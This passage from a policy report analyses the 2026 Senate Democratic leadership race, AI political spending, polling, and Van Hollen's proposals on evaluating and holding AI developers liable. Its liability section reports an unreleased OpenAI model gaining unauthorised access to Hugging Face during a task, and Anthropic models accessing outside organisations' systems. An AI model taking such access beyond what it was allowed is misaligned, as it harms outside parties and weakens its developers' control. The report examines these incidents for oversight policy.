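Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, had attended Schumer's opening forum in 2023. He resigned in November 2026 after revelations of an affair raised national security concerns, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). According to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026), the woman was an alleged Chinese intelligence asset, and lawmakers and states were asking whether Nvidia had evaded the export rules that keep its most advanced chips from China.

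Those questions centred on Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore. On 16 November the Commerce and Justice departments said they had begun investigating it in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls and suspected diversion of chips. In 2025 Nvidia asked Megaspeed for sales records and put it on a "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected one of its sites. Singapore's police had found no offence but were still investigating (The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Megaspeed promised to cooperate with the American investigation, according to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed, firm central to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's scandal, pledges to cooperate*.

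The New York Times reported a more damaging claim about the government's own conduct. Unnamed officials told the paper that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce Department's investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from a senior official there. The Megaspeed investigation then stalled and later moved to the Justice Department, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book". By 1 December there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The investigation's existence was established, but the espionage, chip diversion and improper pressure remained allegations.

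Trump's intervention made the affair politically important. He joined a meeting of Nvidia's board by phone on Sunday 22 November and argued for Huang's return. The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, six days after its chairman had publicly ruled that out (Basu, 2026, *Nvidia's one-man board*). Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 31% the next day, and Trump declared Huang "exonerated".

No finding supported that word. Nvidia had not finished its own inquiry, and federal investigators were still at work. According to Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, the company said its confidence that Huang posed no security risk came from "senior levels" of the government, but it did not identify the officials or their evidence. A White House spokesman confirmed that Trump had been "totally involved".

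Members of both parties reacted angrily, and the Senate scheduled a public hearing for 3 December. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, predicted that Elizabeth Warren and several Republicans on the Banking Committee would "put the screws to these people". Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Republican chair of the Intelligence Committee, called the affair "just the tip of the iceberg" and again demanded tighter chip export controls, which some in Congress now thought could get enough votes to override a veto (Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*).

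The scandal broke in the same weeks as the contest for Senate Democratic leader. It suited Democrats who had campaigned against corruption, and it gave them Republican allies on one part of AI policy, keeping chips from China. Those Republicans could hold that position without supporting independent evaluation of American models or any other duty for AI developers.

### Candidates and AI money in the midterms

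AI companies and investors had prepared for the election more than a year ahead. They worked through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favoured light regulation and a single set of national rules overriding state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First supported stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic donated millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

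AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cited. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a combined figure of $250 million, which includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. White, who runs the tracker, found that most of the combined money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

A large share of the AI money went to one primary. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on the safety of frontier models, sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

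Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, even though Public First had outspent Leading the Future. Leading the Future could count Bores's defeat as a success, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not chosen a candidate who favored light regulation. The race mainly showed that a large amount of AI money could make AI the subject of a campaign.

The networks became more cautious afterwards. Sledge calculated from federal records and independent race ratings that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,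 had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Other Democrats campaigned on regulation more directly. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers. He and Andrews were among the newcomers who would vote for the Senate Democratic leader on 1 December. Sanders said after the election that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country".

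The results do not show how much AI affected the vote. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, including those funded by the side that wanted stronger safeguards. Democrats gained nine Senate seats in an election with many other issues, and a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whatever the AI companies did. The campaign is better evidence of what politicians believed. Candidates thought ties to data centres or AI money would hurt an opponent, and the largest network acted as if it agreed.

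### What voters told pollsters

National polls in the six weeks before the election found large majorities in both parties for regulation. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) two days after that survey ended. Reuters and Ipsos then found that most voters thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported more of the Reuters figures in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The progressive polling group Navigator Research published its results in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*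 (2026).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, right pace about 25%, too slowly 8% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Which party do you trust to do a better job on AI? | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
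| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | Do you support limits on building data centres? | Support 56% |
| Navigator Research | Published 21 October | Americans nationwide | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |

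Quinnipiac's question is the most informative about safety rules because it mentioned a drawback, slower development, and 86% still agreed. But "independent safety standards" doesn't cover any of the issues that divided the drafts in Congress, such as who the evaluators are, whether the government can block a model, and what happens to state laws. When the poll asked what AI companies should do about the pace of development, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill thus had sizeable support, though most people chose something milder.

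Republican voters were more open to regulation than their leaders. In the Reuters poll, 61% of Republicans supported stricter government rules, compared with 80% of Democrats. Support for limiting data centres was lower, at 43% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. Trump had said the week before that several leading developers would voluntarily follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreement included no consequences for companies that broke them.

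People could agree with a pollster about AI without basing their vote on it. Navigator found that Americans increasingly wanted Congress to prioritize AI but still ranked it below inflation and the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, likewise said that AI was not most Americans' chief concern and should not be. More people trusted neither party on AI than trusted either one, and the Democrats' two-point lead over Republicans was too small to be meaningful.

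### What Democrats planned after the election

Within three days of winning both chambers, Democrats described plans for a series of AI bills to Reuters, whose report appeared as Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The bills would pursue three aims:

1. protect consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centres
2. require independent testing of advanced AI systems
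3. clarify when AI companies are liable for harm that their products cause

Trahan planned bills on testing and liability. Her testing bill would have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hoped to chair the House Science Committee, wanted "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", similar to the wording Schumer had used in 2023. Some members also wanted a new committee on AI.

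Trump remained the main obstacle. He had repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from his administration. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, still thought legislation was much more likely than people expected. He said Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, and that a crisis might produce enough support to overcome the president. A few Republican senators had blocked such attachments in 2024.

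If Democrats controlled committees, they could summon executives and demand documents without Trump's consent. Casar wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. As members of the minority, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats could not compel answers in October when they asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways the designers did not intend.

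Schumer said at an event in Washington on 5 November that one of his priorities would be to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. This was the part of the agenda that had the most obvious appeal to voters and the least to do with testing frontier models.

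## Van Hollen's challenge and the case each candidate made

Van Hollen announced on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, that he would run against Schumer. *Van Hollen Challenges Schumer for Senate Majority Leader* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that grassroots groups and several Democratic politicians had been calling for new leadership. Schumer's critics thought he compromised too readily and did not confront Trump forcefully enough.

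Van Hollen represented Maryland in the House from 2003 to 2017 before moving to the Senate, where he became a senior member of the Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills. He presented his candidacy as an answer to voters who wanted "a change from the status quo that isn't working for working people". *Chris Van Hollen’s chances of beating Chuck Schumer to become Senate leader* (Jeyaretnam and Higham, 2026) quotes parts of his statement, none of which mention AI, but he made AI a main theme a week later.

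Schumer replied within minutes. He welcomed a discussion about the future of the caucus, pointed to "55 seats and counting" and wrote, "I have the votes". At a press conference in Denver the next day, Van Hollen said it was important to give Senate Democrats a choice. News From The States' *Battle for US Senate majority leader sets off* (2026) described Schumer as far more likely to win. On 15 November, Van Hollen told television interviewers that he had a path to victory, according to Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Claims Schumer Doesn’t Have All the Votes*. He also accused Schumer's team of trying to scare senators away from supporting him, according to a Politico article quoted in Political Wire's *Van Hollen Pushes Back On Schumer’s Vote Claim* (2026).

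### Van Hollen's earlier work on AI

Van Hollen had never led an AI effort on the scale of Schumer's forums. Over the previous year he had mostly pressured the executive branch. According to Giella, he urged the White House to negotiate tougher guardrails with China. He also led calls in Congress for the Federal Aviation Administration to explain a new AI air traffic management tool and pause it for further testing.

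He called AI safety the most pressing issue facing Congress and wanted independent evaluation of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Giella also mentions his Ready to Work Act, introduced in September, but that bill is about training for the long-term unemployed. It might help workers who lose their jobs to AI, but it would put no duties on AI developers.

### The news conference of 19 November

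Van Hollen set out his case on AI at a news conference in the Capitol on 19 November. Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, reported three demands:

- **Mandatory safeguards.** AI companies would have to follow safety rules set by law.
- **Liability.** Companies would be responsible for harm that their products cause.
- **Changes to procedure.** Powerful corporate interests could no longer keep a bill they opposed waiting indefinitely.

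The word "mandatory" distinguished Van Hollen more clearly from Trump, who preferred voluntary principles, than from Schumer. But Van Hollen also took definite positions on safety rules and liability, which Schumer's roadmap had left to committees.

Van Hollen also argued that Democrats needed a leader who would challenge the companies trying to shape the rules. Technology executives had been prominent at Schumer's opening forum, but Schumer had also opposed powerful companies, most recently over exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

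In the best-known line from the news conference, Van Hollen said the Senate "moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of risks from AI. He said the country needed "a Senate that's equal to the AI age". Congress's record since 2021 supports his point about speed. Procedure explains part of the delay, but not why House Democrats could not agree among themselves about preemption in June 2026.

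### The changes to Senate procedure

The main procedural plan Van Hollen supported came from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, who published it on 8 October, before anyone knew which party would control the Senate. Van Hollen endorsed it at a press conference with Merkley and Tim Kaine of Virginia, according to Talking Points Memo's *Van Hollen Wants Reform on Senate Rules*.

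He went further on the filibuster, although his position softened during the campaign. On 13 November he said it should go (Talking Points Memo, *Van Hollen Says the Filibuster Should Go*). Six days later he said he would personally like to end the 60-vote requirement but did not think the final decision was his (News From The States, *Running for US Senate leader, Van Hollen backs ending filibuster*, 2026). On 30 November, the day before the vote, he called the filibuster "an anti-democratic rule" and asked for a "talking filibuster", in which opponents of a bill would have to hold the floor and argue against it. He added that this was "not a day one issue" (Inquisitr, *Van Hollen pushes filibuster reform with 6 public backers to Schumer's 16*, 2026).

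The table shows how each change would affect the number of votes a measure needs. The first five rows come from the Merkley and Daines plan, as Senator Jeff Merkley's office described it in *Daines, Merkley Announce Sweeping Bipartisan Proposal to “Save the Senate”* (2026). The figures assume that all 100 senators vote.

| Change | Votes needed now | Votes needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| End cloture votes on motions to proceed and on amendments | 60 to end debate | No cloture vote at these stages; still 60 before final passage |
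| End cloture votes on nominations | 51 to end debate | No cloture vote |
| Create a "suspension" calendar for bipartisan bills that a committee has approved | 60 to end debate, 51 to pass | 67 to pass, but quickly |
| Create a fast track for bipartisan bills that a committee has approved | 60 to end debate, 51 to pass | 51 |
| Create a fast track for bipartisan spending bills | 60 to end debate, 51 to pass | The announcement gives a time limit of two days, but no threshold |
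| Require a talking filibuster | 60 to end debate | 51 to pass, once opponents stop talking |
| End the 60-vote requirement | 60 to end debate | 51 |

The plan would also remove the day of waiting before a cloture vote and shorten the debate afterwards, according to Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026). An ordinary AI bill would move faster, and the leader could bring it to the floor without first finding 60 votes, but he would still need four Republicans to end debate before passage.

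The fast track for bipartisan bills could help bills like the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cruz and his allies stopped in 2024. That bill might have qualified, depending on how much Republican support the Senate required to count a bill as bipartisan. Republicans on the committee would gain influence because Democrats would need some of them to support a bill for it to qualify for the lower threshold.

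Adopting any of this would be difficult. Formally amending the standing rules would require votes from at least 11 Republicans. Democrats could instead reinterpret the rules by simple majority, as the Senate had done for nominations. With 56 members, they could lose five votes and still have 51. Some senators who wanted to weaken the filibuster have refused to use this method, which senators call the "nuclear option". In a debate printed in the Congressional Record (2013), a senator recalled that Mike Mansfield, a former Democratic majority leader, had supported lowering the threshold for cloture from 67 to 60 but considered a simple-majority change "a path of destruction to the Senate as an institution".

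A talking filibuster might not require a new rule. Legislative Procedure, a website about how Congress works, argues that senators can already force opponents to hold the floor. But forty-four Republicans taking turns could occupy the Senate for weeks, during which the leader could not easily turn to other business.

Legislative Procedure also objects that the Merkley and Daines plan itself would limit debate and make it harder for individual senators to offer amendments, shifting power from the whole Senate to some of its members. This is a serious objection to Van Hollen's case because he was offering colleagues a more open chamber as well as a faster one.

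The plan was also unlikely to take effect soon, according to Roll Call, and Merkley would need a new Republican partner because Daines was retiring in January. Merkley had also annoyed Democrats whose support he wanted. According to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Merkley Irks Colleagues Amid Push to Change Rules* (2026), he had blocked a vote on a manager's amendment, a package of changes to a bipartisan permitting bill from the senators in charge of it.

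Even abolishing the filibuster would not give Democrats an AI law while Trump opposed one, since he could still veto it.

### Schumer's case

Schumer's main argument was that Democrats had won. Higham pointed out that even the eight Senate gains they were sure of when Van Hollen announced were their largest midterm pickup in the chamber since 1986. Schumer's recruitment of candidates was part of this argument. Sherrod Brown, who had won in Ohio, was already supporting him by 9 November.

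Jacky Rosen of Nevada said Schumer "did the work" to deliver the majority "against all odds". Ruben Gallego of Arizona compared him to a baseball manager who takes a team to the World Series and gets another contract. Kaine, who had not chosen a candidate by 17 November, was weighing the election victory and Schumer's experience in dealing with Trump against voters' demand for change, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Full List of Senators Backing Chris Van Hollen Over Chuck Schumer*.

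Schumer relied less on a public programme than on private conversations with senators, in which a leader can discuss a colleague's committee preferences or home-state concerns. This made his claim to have the votes hard to check. Only 16 senators, including himself, supported him in public, so he needed at least 13 private backers to reach 29.

Schumer responded on AI through a spokesperson, who told Giella on 23 November that Schumer had been working "for months" with incoming committee chairs and other senators on an ambitious agenda so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson said Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and were preparing "comprehensive legislation" to address risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping the United States ahead in innovation.

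The statement did not name a bill or say what developers would have to do. The agenda was probably still unsettled, since the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) had reported three days earlier that Senate Democrats were debating how best to set guardrails quickly. But Schumer's interest in AI predated Van Hollen's challenge. He had asked for a classified briefing in September and had named data centres' energy costs as a priority a week before Van Hollen entered the race.

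### Public endorsements

Senators began taking sides within moments of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Schumer and Van Hollen are facing off for Senate majority leader* (2026). CBS News' *Van Hollen's bid to replace Schumer as leader* (2026) described how an election that Democrats normally settle behind closed doors had put members under pressure to choose in public. Stevenson listed their positions as of 17 November:

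- **For Van Hollen:** Bernie Sanders of Vermont, Jeff Merkley of Oregon, and the senators-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan and Peggy Flanagan of Minnesota.
- **For Schumer:** Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, Catherine Cortez Masto and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, Ruben Gallego and Mark Kelly of Arizona, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Mazie Hirono and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Angus King of Maine, and Jack Reed and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island.
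- **Against Schumer or for new leadership, without endorsing Van Hollen:** Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and the senators-elect Annie Andrews of South Carolina, Adam Hamilton of Kansas, Troy Jackson of Maine, Chris Pappas of New Hampshire and Juliana Stratton of Illinois.

Schumer's list included Van Hollen's fellow senator from Maryland. It also included Kelly, who said Democrats needed a new way forward, and Blumenthal, who had called for "new energy and ideas".

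The public split was largely between returning senators and newcomers. Of the 13 newcomers, two had endorsed Van Hollen, five more had turned away from Schumer or called for new leadership, and only Brown had endorsed Schumer. PBS News' *Senate leadership vote tests newly elected Democrats' promise of change* (2026) treated the ballot as an early test of the newcomers' promises to shake up Washington. Several had won in Republican strongholds, according to Inquisitr's *Schumer and Van Hollen seek support in 13-member incoming class* (2026), and both candidates were courting the uncommitted newcomers.

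AI had little to do with the reasons senators gave. El-Sayed praised Van Hollen's courage in opposing Trump and his experience in the caucus, Sanders wanted Democrats to take on billionaires and special interests, and Merkley spoke of "the people, not the privileged and powerful". All three commented before the news conference on AI, so we can't tell from their comments whether it persuaded anyone. But the public count hardly changed afterwards. Slotkin backed Van Hollen, bringing his side to six including himself, and on the eve of the vote CBS News still counted 16 for Schumer and 6 for Van Hollen.

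Van Hollen claimed the support of about 15 colleagues, according to *The Senators Backing Van Hollen for Senate Majority Leader* (Lee, 2026), but he received 12 votes.

### How their positions on AI compared

On 23 November Van Hollen published a plan in a letter to Hickenlooper. The plan added a ban on recursive self-improvement and a joint committee on AI to what he had said at the news conference. The table compares his positions with Schumer's statements and earlier work.

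| Subject | Van Hollen | Schumer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | AI safety is the most pressing issue facing Congress | AI will be "a top priority" of the new majority |
| Independent evaluation of frontier models | Make it mandatory | Left to committees in 2024; not addressed in his office's November statement |
| Developers' liability | Hold them liable for harm | Left to committees in 2024; not addressed in the November statement |
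| Chip exports to China | Strengthen controls | Strengthen controls |
| Data centres and electricity bills | Protect consumers | Protect consumers |
| Who prepares legislation | Existing committees and a new joint committee | Committee chairs, drawing on work across the caucus |
| Senate procedure | Make it easier to pass bipartisan bills and reform the filibuster | No change mentioned in the November statement |

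The clearest differences in substance were over evaluation, liability and recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen said what the law should do on each, and Schumer had not. But Schumer had not opposed any of the three, and the comprehensive legislation he promised could have covered them all. He had also told committee chairs that they would shape the agenda, which gave him a reason not to announce its contents first.

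The candidates had no documented differences on several other matters. Both wanted to protect workers and defend American infrastructure against cyberattacks, and both had voted in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. In *Chris Van Hollen Wants To Reform The Filibuster*, a commentary on the whole contest, Jones and Easley (2026) saw little "daylight" between the two and drew attention to Van Hollen's promise to reform the Senate.

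Schumer and Van Hollen differed more in their methods than in their aims. In 2024, Schumer had planned to pass separate AI bills as each gained support, but his office now spoke of comprehensive legislation. Van Hollen wanted to start with bipartisan bills that senators had already written while developing a longer-term framework. His approach might have produced a first law sooner, provided the early bills could win four Republican votes and Trump's signature.

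## The AI rules Van Hollen proposed

Van Hollen gave his fullest account of the AI rules he wanted in a letter replying to Senator John Hickenlooper. On 19 November, the day of Van Hollen's news conference, Hickenlooper had written to both candidates that the next majority leader should have "a day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter, which his office published, Hickenlooper credited Schumer's leadership for the party's gains but complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI. He described the two years before the next presidential election as an audition in which Democrats had to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety.

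Hickenlooper wanted the plan to support third-party evaluation, reduce cyber and biological risks, and set clear rules for holding AI companies accountable. He also wanted senators to examine how to promote competition and open-source AI. He asked the next leader only to consider two other ideas, a ban on recursive self-improvement and a select committee on AI.

Van Hollen answered in a three-page letter dated 22 November. Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen's AI Plan for Running the Senate Names Power Bills* (2026) quotes its main passages. He promised an agenda in "three buckets": passing bipartisan AI bills immediately, setting up a joint committee, and giving existing committees more power to oversee the industry. Nearly all the rules were in the first bucket. He took up Hickenlooper's requests on evaluation and accountability, and added proposals on export controls, electricity bills and scams.

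The letter included no bill text, cost estimate or penalty for any of these proposals and named no agency to enforce them. A three-page letter written during a leadership race wouldn't be expected to include such details, but they determine how strict a rule is. Bills and plans by other members of Congress show what Van Hollen would have had to decide.

### Independent evaluation

Van Hollen wanted a law requiring "mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies' models and practices". Developers now test their own models and largely choose what to publish about the results. They usually publish it in a "system card", a document describing a model's abilities, tests and known risks. In a letter published by Senator Britt's office, two Republican and two Democratic senators called such reports the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI and said outside evaluators depend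 on them. Federal law requires nutrition labels on most packaged food but has no similar rule for system cards.

The word "practices" makes the proposal broader than a test of each new model. Testers evaluate a model by finding out what it can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. They evaluate a company's practices by checking whether it protects its models from theft, monitors how its own staff use them and follows its published safety plan. A company could have a fairly safe model but poor security, or the reverse.

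Congress would first have to choose the evaluators. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing on 7 October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. In February, Senator Hickenlooper, Cantwell and two Republicans reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Hickenlooper's office in *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026).

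According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan's House draft would also have formally established CAISI and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but the standards it wrote would have been voluntary. Others wanted evaluators to have more power. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed auditors who could stop a release. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill to place auditors inside AI companies.

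| Proposal | Who would evaluate | What the evaluators or government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Government auditors, or private ones that the government accredits | Prohibit a release; the developer would have to show that its system was suitable |
| Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, September 2026 | Independent auditors inside every frontier lab, reporting to a new federal agency | The agency would license the training and deployment of models |
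| Van Hollen's letter, November 2026 | Independent evaluators, otherwise unspecified | Unspecified |

Van Hollen's proposal could produce a mild law or a strict one, depending on what happens when a model does badly in an evaluation. If evaluators only published their findings, a developer could still release the model and accept the criticism. If a bad result blocked the release, evaluators would have something close to the power to license models, and companies would have much more reason to dispute their methods.

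Those methods are the proposal's weakest point. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research organisation, reviewed a framework for federal regulation of frontier models and objected that it relied on measurements that did not exist. Researchers had no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement or loss of human control. They had not settled how to measure a model's capabilities even for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework left CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. It also used the term "severe risk" throughout its rules on evaluation and liability without defining it.

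The same criticism applies to Van Hollen's letter, since he did not explain what evaluators should look for. Still, a law could start with companies' practices, which are easier to check. An auditor can use existing methods to find out who has access to a model, whether the company kept records of its tests, or whether it left an unfavourable result out of the system card. Congress could meanwhile pay for better tests of models and wait to grant any power to block releases until those tests were reliable.

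The institute also warned about the order in which rules take effect. Preemption can override state laws the day a bill is signed, but a federal testing system takes years to build. If a bipartisan bill on evaluation included preemption to win Republican votes, companies might temporarily face neither state nor federal rules.

Deciding which companies count as "leading" is similarly difficult. Khanna's bill was aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but a fixed list would soon be out of date. A threshold based on training cost is simple to apply but could miss a powerful model built cheaply. The 2024 roadmap favoured rules based on what a system can do, but under such a rule somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it.

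### Liability for models that nobody has released

Van Hollen's most unusual proposal was to make developers liable for "risks created by their internal development" and for models they never intended to release, as well as for their products.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 had shown why this might be needed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, described both in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Senator Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). An unreleased OpenAI model that was trying to complete a task gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. Separately, Anthropic disclosed that its models had inadvertently accessed systems at three outside organisations. One of those models was for internal research only.

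Banks said that for most products the government can rely on tests before public release, but such tests come too late if a model can do damage while its developer is still working on it. He cited a report in which the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, called this gap the "undisclosed-models loophole".

The Hugging Face case shows how liability might work. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that the model had deleted files and copied customers' private data. Hugging Face would have lost money on repairs and lost business, and its customers might have lost work or had their data exposed. All of them could try to sue OpenAI. A state attorney general or a federal agency could also bring a case if the law gave them that power. In an ordinary negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove five things:

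1. **Identity.** The intruder was OpenAI's model. According to Banks, OpenAI did not realise this until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. A victim with only its own records might never find out.
2. **Duty.** OpenAI owed a duty of care to an outside company that was not using the model.
3. **Breach.** OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by giving the model internet access without adequate limits or monitoring.
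4. **Causation.** That failure led to the damage, and the damage was a foreseeable result of it.
5. **Loss.** Hugging Face suffered harm that a court could compensate.

Existing proposals would only partly help. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable if a lack of reasonable care was a "proximate cause" of harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). But a law on products is hard to apply to a model that no customer has bought or used. Laws against hacking are also hard to apply because they generally require a person to have intended the intrusion. Van Hollen's wording would make the developer clearly responsible for a model it had not released.

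The case becomes harder if a criminal steals the unreleased model and uses it to attack a hospital. The hospital would probably sue the developer, since the thief may be abroad or have no money. Mackenzie Arnold explained in a written statement on Schumer's Senate website that a court may treat the criminal's deliberate act as an intervening cause, which breaks the chain between the developer's carelessness and the harm. The law is also unclear about how well companies must secure their models. Congress could settle both points by setting a security standard and stating that a theft does not excuse a developer who failed to meet it.

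In a third version of the case, the model gets into Hugging Face's systems and leaves without doing damage. Van Hollen wanted developers to be liable for "risks", but a private plaintiff usually needs an actual injury to sue. Only a public authority could penalise the developer for a near miss, by fining it or ordering it to change its practices. This part of the proposal therefore depends more than any other part on an enforcing agency, and Van Hollen did not name one. A House Democrat's draft bill of 7 October, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, but would presumably have done little about near misses.

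Opponents of liability worry about its effect on innovation. Reason argued in 2025 that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. A more specific worry is that developers might learn less about their own models. Companies provoke dangerous behaviour in internal tests so they can correct it before release, and one that could be sued over the results might run fewer tests or keep quiet about accidents. Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 gave the victims and Congress information they might not otherwise have had.

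A standard of reasonable care would address the first part of this worry. A developer would have a good defence if it had tested a dangerous model in a sealed environment and watched it closely, but not if it had left the model connected to the internet. The risk that companies would stay silent about incidents is more serious, and liability alone would increase it. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring companies to report incidents, as the Obernolte and Trahan draft would have done, and by treating prompt reports leniently.

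People who win a claim can also collect only what the developer is able to pay. Khanna's bill would have required AI companies to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. If the requirement applied only at release, it would not cover the internal models that concerned Van Hollen.

### Export controls

On national security, Van Hollen promised "legislation to strengthen export controls". The investigation of Megaspeed had just drawn attention to how chips might reach China through companies in other countries. He did not say whether the legislation would cover advanced chips, the equipment for making them, the use of American chips through cloud services abroad, or AI models.

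Controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and models would each need a different kind of enforcement. Officials have to trace chips through resellers, which requires inspectors and cooperative governments. Controlling chipmaking equipment depends heavily on a few allied countries, so Schumer's bill with Kim, Ricketts and Risch put pressure on allies. Models reach users over the internet, so developers would have to know who their users are and where they come from.

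A Commerce Department order in June 2026 showed how badly a control on models can go. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a letter about it from five Democratic senators in August. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safeguards. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. It negotiated with the department for 18 days, and some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

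The senators argued that such "ad hoc and unpredictable" limits encourage customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, MeriTalk reported. Chipmakers similarly argue that Chinese customers who cannot buy American chips will pay for the development of Chinese ones. Both arguments are good reasons to choose carefully what to control and to announce the criteria in advance. They are weaker reasons to reject legislation, because the Commerce Department acted under powers it already had. A statute could define when the government may cut off a model, how much notice it must give and how a company can appeal.

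### Electricity bills, scams and the sector's finances

Van Hollen listed two proposals under affordability. The first was to protect families and small businesses from "high electricity bills from data center expansion". When a data centre needs a lot of power, the local utility may have to build new lines and power stations. If the utility recovers the cost through its general rates, households pay part of it. They may also pay more because the data centre adds to demand for a limited supply of electricity.

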